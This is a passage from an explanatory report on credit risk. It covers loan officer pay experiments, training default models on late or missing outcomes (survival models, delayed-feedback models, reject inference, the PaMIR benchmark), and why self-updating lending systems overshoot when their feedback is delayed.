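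The deterioration was hard to see in advance because the approved borrowers' average credit scores, internal risk ratings and interest rates did not change significantly. But the bank weighed information differently when approving loans. Hard information, such as a credit score, counted for nearly twice as much as before, while soft information, such as an officer's impression from an interview, counted for much less. Heider and Inderst had developed a theoretical model in which loan officers must both find customers and pass on soft information. According to Agarwal and Ben-David, the model predicts this shift when competition between banks increases.

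Credit models also became less useful. Agarwal and Ben-David estimated a default model from the bank's 2004 loans and applied it to its 2005 loans. The model still predicted defaults on the salaried officers' loans, but its predictions had no relation to actual defaults on the bonus group's loans. It failed mainly on loans that were unusually large for the type of borrower, probably because the 2004 data contained few such loans.

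The bank's risk managers checked the pilot every month. At the start of 2006 they reported that defaults were higher than expected, and the bank put everyone back on a salary. Nearly all the pilot's five-year loans were then less than a year old. The bank had kept every loan on its own books, so it had a strong reason to watch them closely.

### An experiment with loan officers in India

In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2011) assigned pay schemes at random. They recruited just over 200 working loan officers from Indian banks and had them judge real applications for unsecured small-business loans of about $3,000 to $10,000. A lender had already processed these applications, so the researchers knew which of its loans had defaulted. Each session included six files: four loans that borrowers had repaid, one that had defaulted and one application the lender had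 declined. The officers didn't know this ratio.

Officers received a payment in rupees for each decision, under one of three main schemes. The break-even formula can be adapted to each scheme to show when approving a loan would pay better than declining it.

| Pay scheme | Approve, borrower repays | Approve, borrower defaults | Decline | Approving pays better if default risk is | Share of files approved | Share of defaulted loans approved |
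|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20 | 0 | 10 | Below 50% | 72% | 72% |
| Volume | 20 | 20 | 0 | Any level | 84% | 81% |
| Reward and penalty | 50 | −100 | 0 | Below 33% | 69% | 61% |

Volume pay raised approvals by about 8 percentage points over the baseline, after adjusting for differences between officers, files and sessions. Officers approved more of the good loans and probably more of the bad ones. The reward-and-penalty scheme reduced approvals by only 0.4 to 3.6 points, but raised the lender's profit per approved loan by $149 to $176. It seems to have made officers better at picking out bad loans, although that result is statistically significant in only one of the two main analyses.

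The evidence that volume pay hurt profits is weaker than the paper's introduction suggests. Profit per approved loan did not fall significantly in the full sample, though it fell by $166 in sessions where officers had to pay a small charge to read more of each file. The full-sample result may be due to the loans' interest rates of 15% to 30%, as the loans were profitable on average under every scheme. Approving more loans doesn't lose the lender money when the marginal loan is still above break-even.

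In some sessions the researchers paid officers three months later instead of immediately. Regulators have often favoured deferred pay as a way to discourage short-term thinking, and it showed some signs of helping under the volume scheme. Officers still approved many more loans than under the baseline, but profit per approved loan fell by $55 with deferred pay, compared with $166 with immediate pay. That difference is only borderline significant (p = 0.10).

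But deferring pay also weakened the scheme that rewarded good lending. When paid immediately, officers on the reward-and-penalty scheme spent more on reading the files than officers on the baseline. When the same pay came three months later, they spent no more. This is a problem for lenders, because a bank making new loans has to wait to learn how they turn out. Cole and colleagues could pay immediately for good decisions only because they already knew the outcomes of the loans.

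Officers on volume pay also tended to give applicants better risk ratings, even though ratings had no effect on pay. If this effect is real, a bank's internal ratings could make its loans look safer just as they were getting riskier. But the effect virtually disappears when the analysis controls for the individual officer and loan.

### What carries over from people to software

These experiments show what can happen to a loan portfolio when approvals count for more than repayment, and some of this doesn't depend on human psychology. However, they can't show how large the effect of an approvals target would be in an automated system, because bonuses don't motivate software.

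The breakdown of the credit model applies most directly to automated lending. A model estimated from past loans describes the kinds of loan the lender used to make. If a system raises approvals by offering larger amounts or accepting unfamiliar borrowers, it makes loans that the model has little data on, whether or not a person is involved. The American pilot also shows why a risk limit may fail. The bank's approval criteria stayed the same and the new loans looked as safe on paper as the old ones, yet more of them defaulted.

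Other effects may be stronger in software. Under the volume scheme in India, an officer who cared only about money would have approved every file, but officers still turned down about one in six. Cole and colleagues think the officers did so out of concern for their careers and reputations. An algorithm optimised for approvals has no career or reputation to protect, so it will approve everyone its constraints allow.

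Delay also affects people and automated systems differently. People put less effort into earning a bonus that arrives late, but it still influences them. If developers give a system a target that includes only what happens in the first two weeks, later repayments have no effect on it. Developers can instead include the expected cost of default in the target, although somebody first has to estimate that cost. The system will then take full account of it, even if the default would happen much later.

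Replacing human judgement with fixed rules doesn't remove the problem. In *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl studied a lender that based its decisions entirely on hard information but paid loan officers for volume. When an application fell short of the cut-off, officers increasingly made further attempts to get it approved. Loans that took more attempts were more likely to default, which suggests that officers were manipulating the information they entered. In a fully automated process, an applicant or broker who can see the decision and resubmit the form has a similar opportunity.

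### A measured case from advertising

Google faced a similar choice between quick revenue and slower losses, and could measure both. In *Focusing on the Long-term*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) studied how Google search users respond to advertisements over time. They started from the premise that a normal A/B test measures the effect of a change during the experiment, which may differ from its effect once users have adapted.

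Showing more adverts on a results page brings in more money at first, but it also lowers the adverts' average quality, as Greg Linden explains in *Focus on the Long-term* (2022), a commentary on the study. People gradually look at and click on adverts less, and may use the service less. The researchers call this declining tendency to interact with adverts "ads blindness", and the opposite change "ads sightedness".

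A company can separate this slow change from the immediate effect by showing two groups of users different numbers of adverts for a long period, then showing both groups the same pages. If the group that saw more adverts now clicks less often than the other group, its past experience must have changed its behaviour.

Google's summary of the study, *Focus on the Long-Term*, reports that the quality of the adverts people had previously seen or clicked drove blindness and sightedness. Quality meant both how relevant an advert was and how good the page behind it was. The researchers used these results to build a model that predicts the long-term effect of a change from short-term measures. According to Linden, the work showed that Google could earn more in the long run by showing fewer adverts, and the company cut advertising on mobile devices by 50%.

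Each extra advert is like the marginal loan in the five-group example. The best adverts are shown first, and each one added raises this week's revenue but lowers average quality. Hohnhold and colleagues say that much of their method isn't specific to advertising and could help measure other long-term changes in how people use websites.

The comparison is limited in two ways. Google's losses came from users changing their habits in response to what they saw, whereas a risky loan is a poor bet from the day the lender makes it, even if the borrower's behaviour never changes. Google can also show fewer adverts and hope that users start paying attention again, but a lender that tightens its cut-off still has to collect on the loans it has already made.

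## Training on outcomes that are late and missing

A lender estimates an applicant's default risk from the loans it has already made. But recent borrowers haven't had time to default, and the lender can't observe whether the applicants it declined would have repaid. A model that ignores either problem will usually underestimate default risk, so the lender may approve loans that lose money even if its approval cut-off is right.

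### When open loans count as good

A lender that wants to train a model on recent loans has to decide how to handle those that are still open. The easiest option is to label every loan without a default as repaid.

Suppose a lender makes 1,200 loans a month. In every monthly vintage, 10% of the loans default within 12 months, at a steady ten a month. The lender trains its model on its latest twelve vintages, which are now 1 to 12 months old. The oldest shows the full 10%, but the youngest shows only 0.8%. Across all twelve, the default rate in the training data is

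10% × (1 + 2 + … + 12) ÷ (12 × 12) = 5.4%

If lending had grown by 10% a month, the youngest vintages would also be the largest, and the default rate in the training data would be 4.5%. The rate could be even lower in real data, because an instalment loan takes about four months to reach 90 days past due. If the same defaults were spread evenly between months 5 and 12, the rate would be 3.8%, or 2.7% with the same growth.

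An error of this size changes who gets a loan. In the earlier example with five groups of applicants, the lender should have declined anyone with a default risk above 14.3%. If a model understated every group's risk by the same proportion, the 18% group would appear to have a risk of 9.8%. The lender would approve that group, and lifetime profit would fall from $362,000 to $310,000. With 10% monthly growth, even the 30% group would appear to have a risk of only 13.5%. The lender would then approve everyone, and lifetime profit would fall to $90,000.

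The error is larger for types of borrower the lender has only recently started to serve, so the lender can't correct it by scaling up all its predictions equally. Suppose the lender began taking customers from a new broker four months ago, and 20% of them will default within a year. Their loans are 1 to 4 months old, and their average default rate so far is 4.2%. The lender's established customers have a true rate of 10% and a rate so far of 5.4%. A model trained on these labels would rate the broker's customers as safer, although they are twice as likely to default.

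### Waiting for loans to mature

The simplest remedy is to train only on loans that are at least 12 months old. Their labels are correct, so the lender gets the correct figure of 10%. But the newest training data is then a year old, or three years old if the model must predict defaults over a full 36-month term, so the model reflects the borrowers, prices and economy of that time.

Keeping recent loans only if they have already ended biases the data the other way, toward defaults. In a six-month-old vintage of 1,200 loans, 60 borrowers have defaulted and perhaps 36 have repaid early. If the lender drops the 1,104 open loans, the default rate appears to be 60 out of 96, or 62.5%.

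In *PaMIR*, Liashkov, Varshavskiy and colleagues (2026) point out this problem in an existing test of prediction models. The test trains models on loans that the American platform LendingClub issued before 2016, then scores them on loans from 2016. It keeps only finished loans, so its latest training loans include too many early defaults and early repayments. It also leaves no gap between the two periods. Many of the training loans ended after the start of 2016, so a lender at that date couldn't have known their outcomes.

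### Survival models

Survival models, such as the hazard models described earlier, can use open loans because they count each loan only for the months the lender observed it. A loan that defaults in month t contributes the probability Sₜ₋₁ × hₜ, and one still open after t months contributes Sₜ, the probability of surviving that long.

Here is the calculation for the twelve vintages in the example:

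| Month on book | Loans open at the start of that month | Defaults during it | Hazard | Estimated default rate so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14,400 | 120 | 0.83% | 0.8% |
| 6 | 8,050 | 70 | 0.87% | 5.0% |
| 12 | 1,090 | 10 | 0.92% | 10.0% |

The model recovers the correct 10% from the same data that seemed to show 5.4%. All 14,400 loans contribute, including those made last month.

The later hazards are much less certain than the early ones. Only one vintage has reached month 12, and its hazard for that month depends on ten defaults, a number that could easily be a third higher or lower by chance. The method also assumes that new loans will behave at 12 months as older loans did, which can be wrong when the economy changes.

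### Chapelle's joint model of outcome and delay

Advertisers have a similar problem on a shorter timescale. Someone who clicks on an advert may buy the product up to a month later, so advertisers can't yet tell whether yesterday's click will lead to a sale. In *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, Chapelle (2014) dealt with this by fitting two models together, one for whether the purchase ever happens and one for how long it takes.

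The method carries over to loans if default takes the place of purchase. The first model gives p, the probability that a borrower will ever default. It is a logistic regression, a standard formula that converts a weighted sum of the borrower's characteristics into a probability. The second covers the time to default among borrowers who do default. It assumes an exponential distribution, in which the chance of default per month, λ, stays constant and the average wait is 1/λ months. Both p and λ can differ between borrowers. Each loan then contributes one of two terms:

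- for a default after t months, p × λe^(−λt)
- for no default after t months, (1 − p) + p × e^(−λt)

The second term adds up the two reasons why a loan might still be in good standing: the borrower will never default, or will default but hasn't yet. From this, the probability that an open loan will eventually default is

p × e^(−λt) ÷ [(1 − p) + p × e^(−λt)]

If p is 10% and the average wait is six months, this probability is 8.6% after one month, 3.9% after six and 1.5% after twelve. A loan still open after a year therefore counts as almost certainly good, while a month-old one gives very little evidence either way.

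One way to fit such a model is to start with rough estimates, calculate this probability for every open loan, use the results as partial labels to improve the estimates, and repeat until the estimates settle. After training, the lender keeps the first model and discards the second, as *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (2019) explains.

The exponential distribution fits loans poorly because it makes default most likely right after funding, when default is impossible. A lender could measure the delay from month four instead, or choose a more flexible distribution. *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction* (2018) doesn't assume a fixed shape for the distribution. *Delayed Feedback Modeling for the Entire Space Conversion Rate Prediction* (2020) divides the delay into days, with a final category for longer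 delays, and estimates the probability of each from features of the user, the product and the context.

A more serious problem is that a lender can't tell from young loans whether a few borrowers will default soon or many will default later. Suppose 10% of one group will eventually default, after an average of six months, and 20% of another will, after an average of twelve. Under Chapelle's assumptions, 3.9% of the first group and 4.4% of the second will have defaulted after three months. By month 24, the figures will be 9.8% and 17.3%. With only three months of data, a lender would struggle to tell these groups apart, however good its software.

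Safari, Altman and Loughin (2017) say in *Display advertising* that the joint model also takes a lot of computation, though it is less biased than ordinary logistic regression, which is easy to fit but underestimates the purchase rate if it ignores delays. *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training* adds that a separate delay model would make a live system significantly more complex and costly.

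The benefit may be modest too. *Unbiased Delayed Feedback Label Correction for Conversion Rate Prediction* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) compared several methods on 6.4 million advert clicks, using three weeks of data for training. It measured accuracy by AUC, which in lending is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk score than a randomly chosen borrower who repays. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. With a simple neural network, treating every click without a purchase as a failure gave an AUC of 0.821, compared with 0.844 using the true final outcomes. Chapelle's method reached 0.826, closing about a quarter of the gap.

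Wang and colleagues' own method reached 0.840. They set an artificial cutoff before data collection ended and checked which cases still open at that point later ended in a purchase. They used these outcomes to train a second model that estimates how likely each open case is to be mislabelled. The result is promising, but it comes from the method's developers and from purchases that mostly happen within days. A lender using the same approach would have to set its cutoff many months back.

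### Old complete data or recent incomplete data

Wang and colleagues describe the choice as a trade-off between a model's freshness and the correctness of its labels. In their experiment, the best pretend deadline was about a week before the real one. A shorter gap left more labels wrong, and a longer one made the data too old.

Some advertising systems try to avoid waiting for outcomes. *Capturing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Elapsed-Time Sampling* describes an earlier approach that records each new case as a failure immediately, then adds a second, successful record if a purchase follows. Applied to loans, this would label every borrower good at first, then add a contradictory bad record for each defaulter. If 10 out of 100 borrowers default, 10 of the lender's 110 records are bad, which is 9.1% instead of 10%. A system that retrains constantly on these records would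 also react mostly to the good labels, since they arrive first.

None of these methods solves the problem when loans are getting worse. Suppose the lender in the example loosened its standards six months ago, and the 12-month default rate on loans made since then is 20% instead of 10%. If the lender waits for loans to mature, it will still estimate 10%, and the first of the riskier vintages won't enter its data for another six months. A survival model that pools all twelve vintages gives 11.6%, because the riskier loans affect only the early hazards. If the model gives newer vintages their own hazards and assumes that defaults will stay at double the old rate, it will get close to 20%. But the lender can't yet check that assumption, since the extra defaults might just be happening sooner.

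Csaba, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning*, measured how much accuracy an image classifier loses when its labels arrive late and the data keep changing. At each step, the model classified a batch of new images, then trained on the correct labels for a batch from some steps earlier. On the largest dataset, with 39 million images, accuracy was 20.2% with no delay and 11.7% with a delay of 100 steps. A delay of ten steps caused about half of that loss. The loss was smaller on satellite images, which changed less over time.

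Extra computation recovered only part of the lost accuracy. More training on old labels doesn't show what has changed since. Csaba and colleagues also tried 12 existing methods that learn from new images before their labels arrive, and none did better than training on the delayed labels with the same amount of computation. Their method, which concentrates on the older labelled images that most resemble the newest unlabelled ones, worked better in most cases. With a delay of 100 steps, it recovered 87% of the lost accuracy on one dataset, 45% on another, 16% on the largest and none on the fourth.

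A lender could do something similar by giving more weight to matured loans whose borrowers resemble its current applicants. This should help if the mix of applicants has changed, but it won't help if the same kind of borrower has become more likely to default, as might happen in a recession.

### What the PaMIR benchmark measures

PaMIR, whose latest version is a draft from 5 October 2026, tests credit models on labels that arrive late. It combines 19 public datasets with 1.24 million loans, card accounts and companies. Its standard test uses at most 20,000 applications from each dataset. Applications arrive one at a time, and the model gives each a final score on arrival. The outcomes of the latest 1,000 applications stay hidden, or fewer in small datasets. The model first trains when at least three defaults and three good outcomes are known, then retrains after every ten further defaults.

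Liashkov and colleagues report results for two basic models, logistic regression and gradient boosting, without tuning. Gradient boosting combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. For comparison, they trained both models on a random 70% of each dataset and tested them on the rest, with no delay.

| Average AUC | Logistic regression | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|
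| No delay, random split | 0.725 | 0.785 |
| Delayed labels, all scored applications | 0.717 | 0.753 |
| Scored with fewer than 100 known outcomes | 0.606 | 0.600 |
| 100–299 | 0.684 | 0.667 |
| 300–999 | 0.702 | 0.717 |
| 1,000–2,999 | 0.722 | 0.761 |
| 3,000–9,999 | 0.721 | 0.774 |

The more complex model did better overall, but only once it had about 300 outcomes to learn from. A lender launching a new product might therefore be better off starting with a simple model. Comparisons between rows are rough because some datasets are missing from some rows.

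Liashkov and colleagues also varied how often a logistic regression retrained on Taiwanese credit card data, using 5,000 applications and a delay of 500. The model retrained 105 times when it did so after every 10 new defaults (AUC 0.7213), 27 times after every 40 (0.7174) and 11 times after every 100 (0.7132). On this one dataset, retraining nearly ten times as often raised the AUC by less than 0.01.

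These results can't show how well a model performs when the economy changes. Most of the sources have no loan dates, so PaMIR puts the applications in random order and its data contain no drift over time. A delay leaves the model with fewer outcomes to learn from, but older outcomes are as relevant as new ones. This is probably why cutting the delay from 1,000 applications to 250 raised the average AUC by only 0.002. Without drift, the retraining test can show the value of having more labels, but not the value of keeping up with change.

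PaMIR also leaves out the bias from counting open loans as good. In its test, good and bad outcomes become known after the same delay, but a real lender learns about defaults first. AUC measures only how well a model ranks borrowers. If a model halved everyone's predicted risk, its AUC would stay the same, but the lender would approve far too many people.

Training on old loans is also risky because the files often include information recorded after the lending decision. Liashkov and colleagues removed 31 columns of such information from the records of Bondora, a European lending platform. Thirty of them together predicted default perfectly, with an AUC of 1.000, compared with 0.768 for the information available at application. A model trained on the full file would perform extremely well in testing but fail on new applications, which lack the later information.

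All of PaMIR's authors work for zypl.ai, which makes software for generating artificial credit data, and the benchmark includes a tool for testing such data. They disclose this conflict of interest, and the report doesn't evaluate the company's own generators.

### Declined applicants leave no outcome

A lender that waits will eventually have a label for an open loan, but not for a declined applicant. Even if that person borrows elsewhere, the amount and price will probably differ, so the outcome is only a rough guide to whether they would have repaid the loan they were denied.

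These missing labels do little harm if the software bases its decisions only on recorded data, the new model uses the same data, and the lender keeps approving the same kinds of people. They cause problems when decisions depend on information the model doesn't have. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of staff who turn down applicants because of a court judgment that isn't in the model's data. The approved applicants are then safer than declined applicants with the same recorded data, so the model will underestimate the risk of anyone with that profile.

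Loosening the cut-off is risky even without hidden information. In the five-group example, a lender that has approved only the three safest groups has no outcomes for the 18% and 30% groups, so its model has to predict their risk by extrapolating from safer borrowers. A logistic regression continues the trend it found among approved applicants, which may not hold for riskier ones. Models built from decision trees can't continue a trend beyond the range of their data, so they tend to treat a new applicant like the most similar applicants in that data. If such a model gave the 18% group the 10% risk of the riskiest group in its data, the lender would expect to earn $30 a loan but would lose $26.

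### Guessing how declined applicants would have repaid

Reject inference means estimating the missing outcomes of declined applicants and training on those estimates. It is hard to test because the lender doesn't know the true outcomes. Testing on approved applicants doesn't solve this, since they aren't the people whose outcomes were missing.

Kozodoi and colleagues had unusually good data for such a test because Monedo, a financial technology company that made very small loans in Spain, had approved 1,967 applications at random, including some it would normally have declined. Borrowers fell behind on payments for at least three consecutive months on 66% of these loans, compared with 39% of the 39,579 loans approved normally. The researchers trained models on the normally approved loans, with or without the 18,047 declined applications, and tested them on the random sample.

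| Method | Treatment of declined applicants | AUC | Bad loans among those the model would approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | Trains on approved applicants only | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Label all as bad | Assumes nobody would have repaid | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Hard cut-off | Labels each good or bad by its score from the existing model | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Parcelling | Groups them by score and labels a share of each group as bad | 0.804 | 24.0% |
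| Reweighting | Gives more weight to approved applicants who are typical of all applicants | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Two-step Heckman model | Models the approval decision as well as the outcome | 0.803 | 23.8% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | Labels only a carefully chosen subset | 0.817 | 22.1% |

The last column is an average over approval rates of 20% to 40%, the range Monedo had used in the past.

Most of the established methods barely improved on ignoring declined applicants, and some made the model much worse. Labelling every declined applicant as bad trains a model to repeat the lender's past decisions, including its mistakes. The hard cut-off and parcelling methods rely on scores from a model trained without declined applicants' outcomes, so its errors can end up in the new labels. Parcelling can correct for this if the lender knows how much riskier the declined applicants are, but the lender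 is trying to find that out. Reweighting can't help with types of applicants the lender has never approved. The Heckman model performs poorly when approvals closely track repayment, as they do if the old model was accurate.

Bias-aware self-learning, the researchers' own method, tries to avoid these problems by guessing outcomes for fewer declined applicants. It first sets aside those who are very different from approved applicants, because guesses about them would be unreliable, and those who are very similar, because they would add little. A simple model then labels only the cases it is most confident about in a random sample of the rest, adding more bad labels than good ones. A more powerful model trains on the enlarged data. The process repeats until the results stop improving.

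In computer simulations, the method produced a small gain, recovering about a quarter of the accuracy lost through missing outcomes. It helped only when the lender approved fewer than 20% of applicants, in a simulated population where 30% were good risks. The Heckman model did better if staff overrode more than about a fifth of the model's decisions.

Kozodoi and colleagues got a larger benefit from changing how they evaluated models. A lender that tests a model only on people it approved can badly misjudge the model's performance. In one simulation, a lender testing this way would have expected 1.4% of newly approved loans to go bad, when the true figure was 21%. Their method randomly assigns each declined applicant an outcome, using the default probability from an existing model, then measures how well the model being tested performs on all applicants. It repeats this many times and averages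 the results. On the Monedo data, the typical error in estimating a model's AUC fell from 0.123 to 0.011. In the simulations, the error was still substantial, but the method was more accurate than testing on approved applicants alone, even when the starting probabilities were poor.

The researchers estimate that better evaluation could raise a lender's return by up to 5.67 cents per dollar lent, compared with up to 2.07 cents for better training. They also put the gain from evaluation at $29.27 on an average loan of $375, but that is 7.8 cents per dollar, more than their stated maximum. The estimates use loan terms typical of the American market, not Monedo's own. The study covers one lender, and three of its five authors worked there at the time. Both methods require the lender to keep data on people it turned down, which raises privacy concerns.

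### Approving a few applicants at random

The most reliable way to learn how declined applicants would repay is to lend to some of them. If the lender picks them at random, their outcomes show the risk of the whole group. *Credit Scoring for Micro-Loans* (Dubina, Kang and Suh, 2019) describes this approach at Balancehero, a company that offers very small loans. Its first model had only 2,200 labelled examples. The company later ignored the credit score for a small share of people to make its training data less biased. The paper suggests reject inference if this costs too much.

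About 1,300 of Monedo's 1,967 randomly approved loans went bad. At the normal rate, about 770 would have, so random approval led to roughly 530 extra bad loans. Kozodoi and colleagues assume loans of $375 at 17.33% interest, with half of the amount due recovered after default. On those terms, each bad loan brings in about $220 less than a good one, so the sample would have cost roughly $117,000. Larger loans would make it much more expensive.

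A lender can reduce the cost by sampling mainly from applicants just above its cut-off. In the five-group example, lending to someone in the 18% group costs $26 on average, compared with $110 in the 30% group. The lender would need about 430 loans, costing around $11,000, to be reasonably sure that the 18% group's risk is above the break-even point of 14.3%. It might also find that half the group is much safer than the other half. In the earlier version of the example where this was true, approving the safer half added $58,000 in profit per 10,000 applicants. But the lender would learn nothing about the 30% group from these loans, and one with much smaller volumes might never earn back the cost.

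The lender also has to record each applicant's chance of selection. If it approves 2% of the people just above the cut-off, it has to count each approved applicant 50 times when it estimates the risk of the whole group. A few unexpected defaults can then change the estimate considerably. Strict limits on the number and size of these loans keep losses down but also slow learning.

Random approvals don't make labels arrive any sooner. If a lender approves a random sample of applicants today, it won't know their 12-month default rate for a year, and by then the applicant pool or the economy may have changed. To keep its estimates current, the lender has to keep approving a few people at random every month and accept that some of those loans will lose money.

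## How a self-updating system behaves when its feedback is late

A self-updating system changes its own model, cut-off or prices in live use, without a person approving each change. Each update affects which loans the lender makes next, and the system uses the results of those loans to make later updates. But by the time the loans' outcomes are known, the system has changed many more times. It can build on a mistake for months, or keep correcting one it has already fixed.

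### Four ways to update a lending system

Lenders can update a system in several ways, and only some of them remove people from the process.

| Arrangement | What changes | Does a person approve each change? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled refit | Staff retrain the model on newer loans, perhaps every quarter, and test it before release | Yes | Live lending |
| Automatic recalibration | Software rescales predicted risks to match recent defaults, but ranks applicants as before | No | Live lenders recalibrate, though possibly with human approval |
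| Continuous online learning | The model adjusts itself whenever new outcomes arrive | No | Tests on past or simulated data |
| AI agent that edits lending policy | A language model with access to software tools rewrites the lender's rules | Depends on the design | Proposals and related simulations |

Recalibration can change who gets a loan. If recent defaults are 20% higher than predicted, the software might multiply every predicted risk by 1.2. An applicant rated at 12.5% would then be rated at 15%, above the 14.3% cut-off from the five-group example.

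Upstart updates its models frequently, but this doesn't prove that its system is self-updating, because people may still approve each update, including the recalibrations covered in the next section.

There is much less evidence about AI agents. *Agentic AI for Autonomous, Explainable, and Real-Time Credit Risk Decision-Making* (2026) proposes agents that make credit decisions in real time and keep learning from borrowers' outcomes. Such agents could decide that quickly, but they would have to wait for the outcomes before learning from them. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026) describes a working prototype that only checks applications against a lender's existing policy. The prototype found most of the known exceptions, but it raised some false alarms and could not replace a full manual review.

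In *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, Akhtyamov (2026) simulates a system that is closer to an agent that edits policy. The system rewrites parts of its own "harness", meaning its instructions, its use of software tools and the way it combines them. It edits a compliance screen rather than a loan cut-off, and a random search rather than a language model proposes the edits.

### How one update affects the next

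Suppose Monday's update lowers the predicted risk of self-employed applicants. The lender approves more of them that week, and brokers who notice may send more. These new borrowers make up a growing share of the loan book, but none of them can reach 90 days past due for about four months, and the system keeps updating during that time.

Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, distinguish several ways in which a decision can affect later data, and four of them apply here:

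- The lender learns about repayment only from the people it approves.
- A higher interest rate can make a borrower more likely to default.
- Repaying or defaulting changes the borrower's credit score, which the model may use next time.
- People from groups that the lender often declines may stop applying.

In the basic diagram, an outcome arrives one step after the decision. If a lender updates weekly and waits nine months for results, the gap is about 39 steps.

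If a self-updating system counts open loans as good, new loans will look safer than they are, as the loans to the new broker's customers did in the previous section. The system would then approve more of these borrowers. This would add more young loans and lower the apparent default rate further, until enough defaults arrived to reverse the trend.

### How much the lender lends before the first result

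If the system updates weekly and results take nine months to arrive, it makes about 39 updates before it receives the first results from any one of them. A lender that makes $50m of loans a month will have lent $450m by then. Only about $11.5m of that is from the first week, under the version whose results have just arrived.

Suppose the first update contained an error that adds two percentage points to lifetime losses, and the later updates didn't correct it. The first week's loans will lose an extra $230,000, but all the loans made before the first result will lose an extra $9m in total. Reverting to the old model protects only future lending. The lender can't recall the $450m, and if it tries to sell the loans, informed buyers will pay less for them.

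Updating less often would not reduce this amount, because one bad update left in place for nine months would also affect $450m of lending. Fewer updates would leave the lender with fewer untested versions to investigate. To lower the exposure, though, the lender has to lend less under the new version or get reliable results sooner.

Bad results also keep arriving after the lender has fixed the problem. If it returns to its earlier policy in month nine, the loans it made in month eight won't be nine months old until month 17. A system that treats those results as evidence about its current lending will keep tightening its approval criteria.

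### When late corrections overshoot

A simple equation shows how this can go wrong. Let x(t) be the gap between the loss rate on loans made in month t and the lender's target. The lender sees this gap only after d months. Each month, it corrects its lending by a fraction k of the latest gap it can see:

x(t+1) = x(t) − k x(t−d)

Giladi, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2019), in *At Stability's Edge*, analyse the same equation for neural networks trained on many computers at once, where corrections also arrive late. They show that the gap shrinks to zero only if k is positive and below

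2 sin(π/(4d + 2)), with the angle in radians.

| Delay | Largest stable monthly correction |
|---|---|
| None | 200% of the observed gap |
| 3 months | 44.5% |
| 6 months | 24.1% |
| 9 months | 16.5% |
| 12 months | 12.6% |
| 24 months | 6.4% |

For long delays, the limit is roughly π/(2d + 1), so doubling the delay about halves the safe correction. The corrections made during one delay period shouldn't add up to more than about one and a half times the gap, and updating more often doesn't raise that total. With a nine-month delay and weekly corrections, the limit is about 4% of the gap a week.

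Suppose a lender's target loss rate is 6%, its actual rate has been 7% for at least a year, and it sees results after 12 months. It begins correcting in month 0.

| Monthly correction | First low | Next high | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the observed gap | 5.9% in month 35 | About 6.0% | Settles at the target |
| 10% | 5.25% in month 22 | 6.5% in month 49 | Swings slowly shrink |
| 20% | 4.0% in month 17 | 9.6% in month 40 | Swings grow |

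At 20%, the lender's new loans are exactly on target by month 5. But it is still looking at loans from a year earlier, which are losing 7%, so it keeps tightening until month 17. It then sees loss rates below its target and loosens for about two years, again going too far. The first low, a 4% loss rate, means the lender is turning away borrowers it wanted to serve, even though it might look like a success.

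Giladi and colleagues tested the theory on an image classifier. They trained it until it settled, then added delays and varied the size of the corrections. As predicted, the largest correction that kept it stable was inversely proportional to the delay. They also found that momentum, which carries part of each change into the next, makes training with long delays less stable. A lender that tightens partly because it tightened last month could have the same problem.

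Correcting more often may not help the lender reach its target sooner. *A Tight Convergence Analysis for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Delayed Updates* (Arjevani, Shamir and Srebro, 2018) studies the same kind of process and finds that, without random noise, updating constantly on delayed feedback has no better guarantee than making one correction, waiting for its result and then making the next. With noise, the delay eventually matters very little, because averaging out the noise already takes a long time. But this result requires many updates relative to the delay and assumes that the best setting stays the same. A lender with a 12-month delay could wait years for that benefit while its market changed.

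Some newer methods adjust for the delay. *IGT-OMD* (Amoh, Parker and Marrero, 2026) tracks how many past decisions have no result yet and makes smaller updates when that number has been high. When a result arrives, it also recalculates what the result implies for the current model, instead of applying a correction meant for an old one. In a controlled experiment, this recalculation made no difference at the shortest delay but improved results by 9.5% at a delay of 50 rounds. The paper's tests used route-finding and control problems, not loans.

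The equation assumes one fixed delay, whereas real loans default at many ages. (Giladi and colleagues found that the inverse relationship also holds for delays that vary randomly.) It also assumes that the lender knows how much a change in its cut-off will change losses, and that the economy stays constant. At 20%, the next low would be a loss rate of −0.6%, which is impossible. Real swings would eventually stop growing, because the lender would run out of applicants to decline or managers would step in.

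The most important assumption is that the system ignores its own earlier corrections. A lender could record them, estimate their effect on loans that haven't matured, and correct only the remaining gap. This would prevent most of the overshooting if the estimates were good. A full refit also works differently, because it replaces the old risk estimates instead of adding another correction to the current setting. The 12.6% limit therefore applies to systems that repeatedly adjust a cut-off or price, not to every model that retrains each month.

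### Which update caused the loss?

Suppose the lender makes about 1,150 loans a week, each for $10,000, and 10% of them default. By chance alone, the default rate in a typical week would be about 0.9 percentage points above or below 10%. Two consecutive versions would have to differ by about 2.5 points before the lender could be reasonably sure that one was worse.

Suppose each weekly update raises the default rate by 0.1 percentage points, so that after 39 updates it has risen by 3.9 points. The lender could easily see the deterioration by comparing the first three months of loans with the last three, but it couldn't tell which updates were responsible. To detect a difference of 0.1 points between two versions, it would need about 720,000 loans under each, which would take 12 years per version.

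More loans wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the versions ran one after another. Over nine months, a competitor may have started taking the safest customers, or unemployment may have risen. Updates can also interact. A looser cut-off might be safe at the old prices but unsafe after a later update raises them for the riskiest borrowers. Undoing either change would then reduce losses, so it makes little sense to blame one of them for the whole loss. Later versions also learned from borrowers whom earlier versions had selected, so removing one bad update doesn't remove its influence on them.

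### Why validating one version doesn't cover the next

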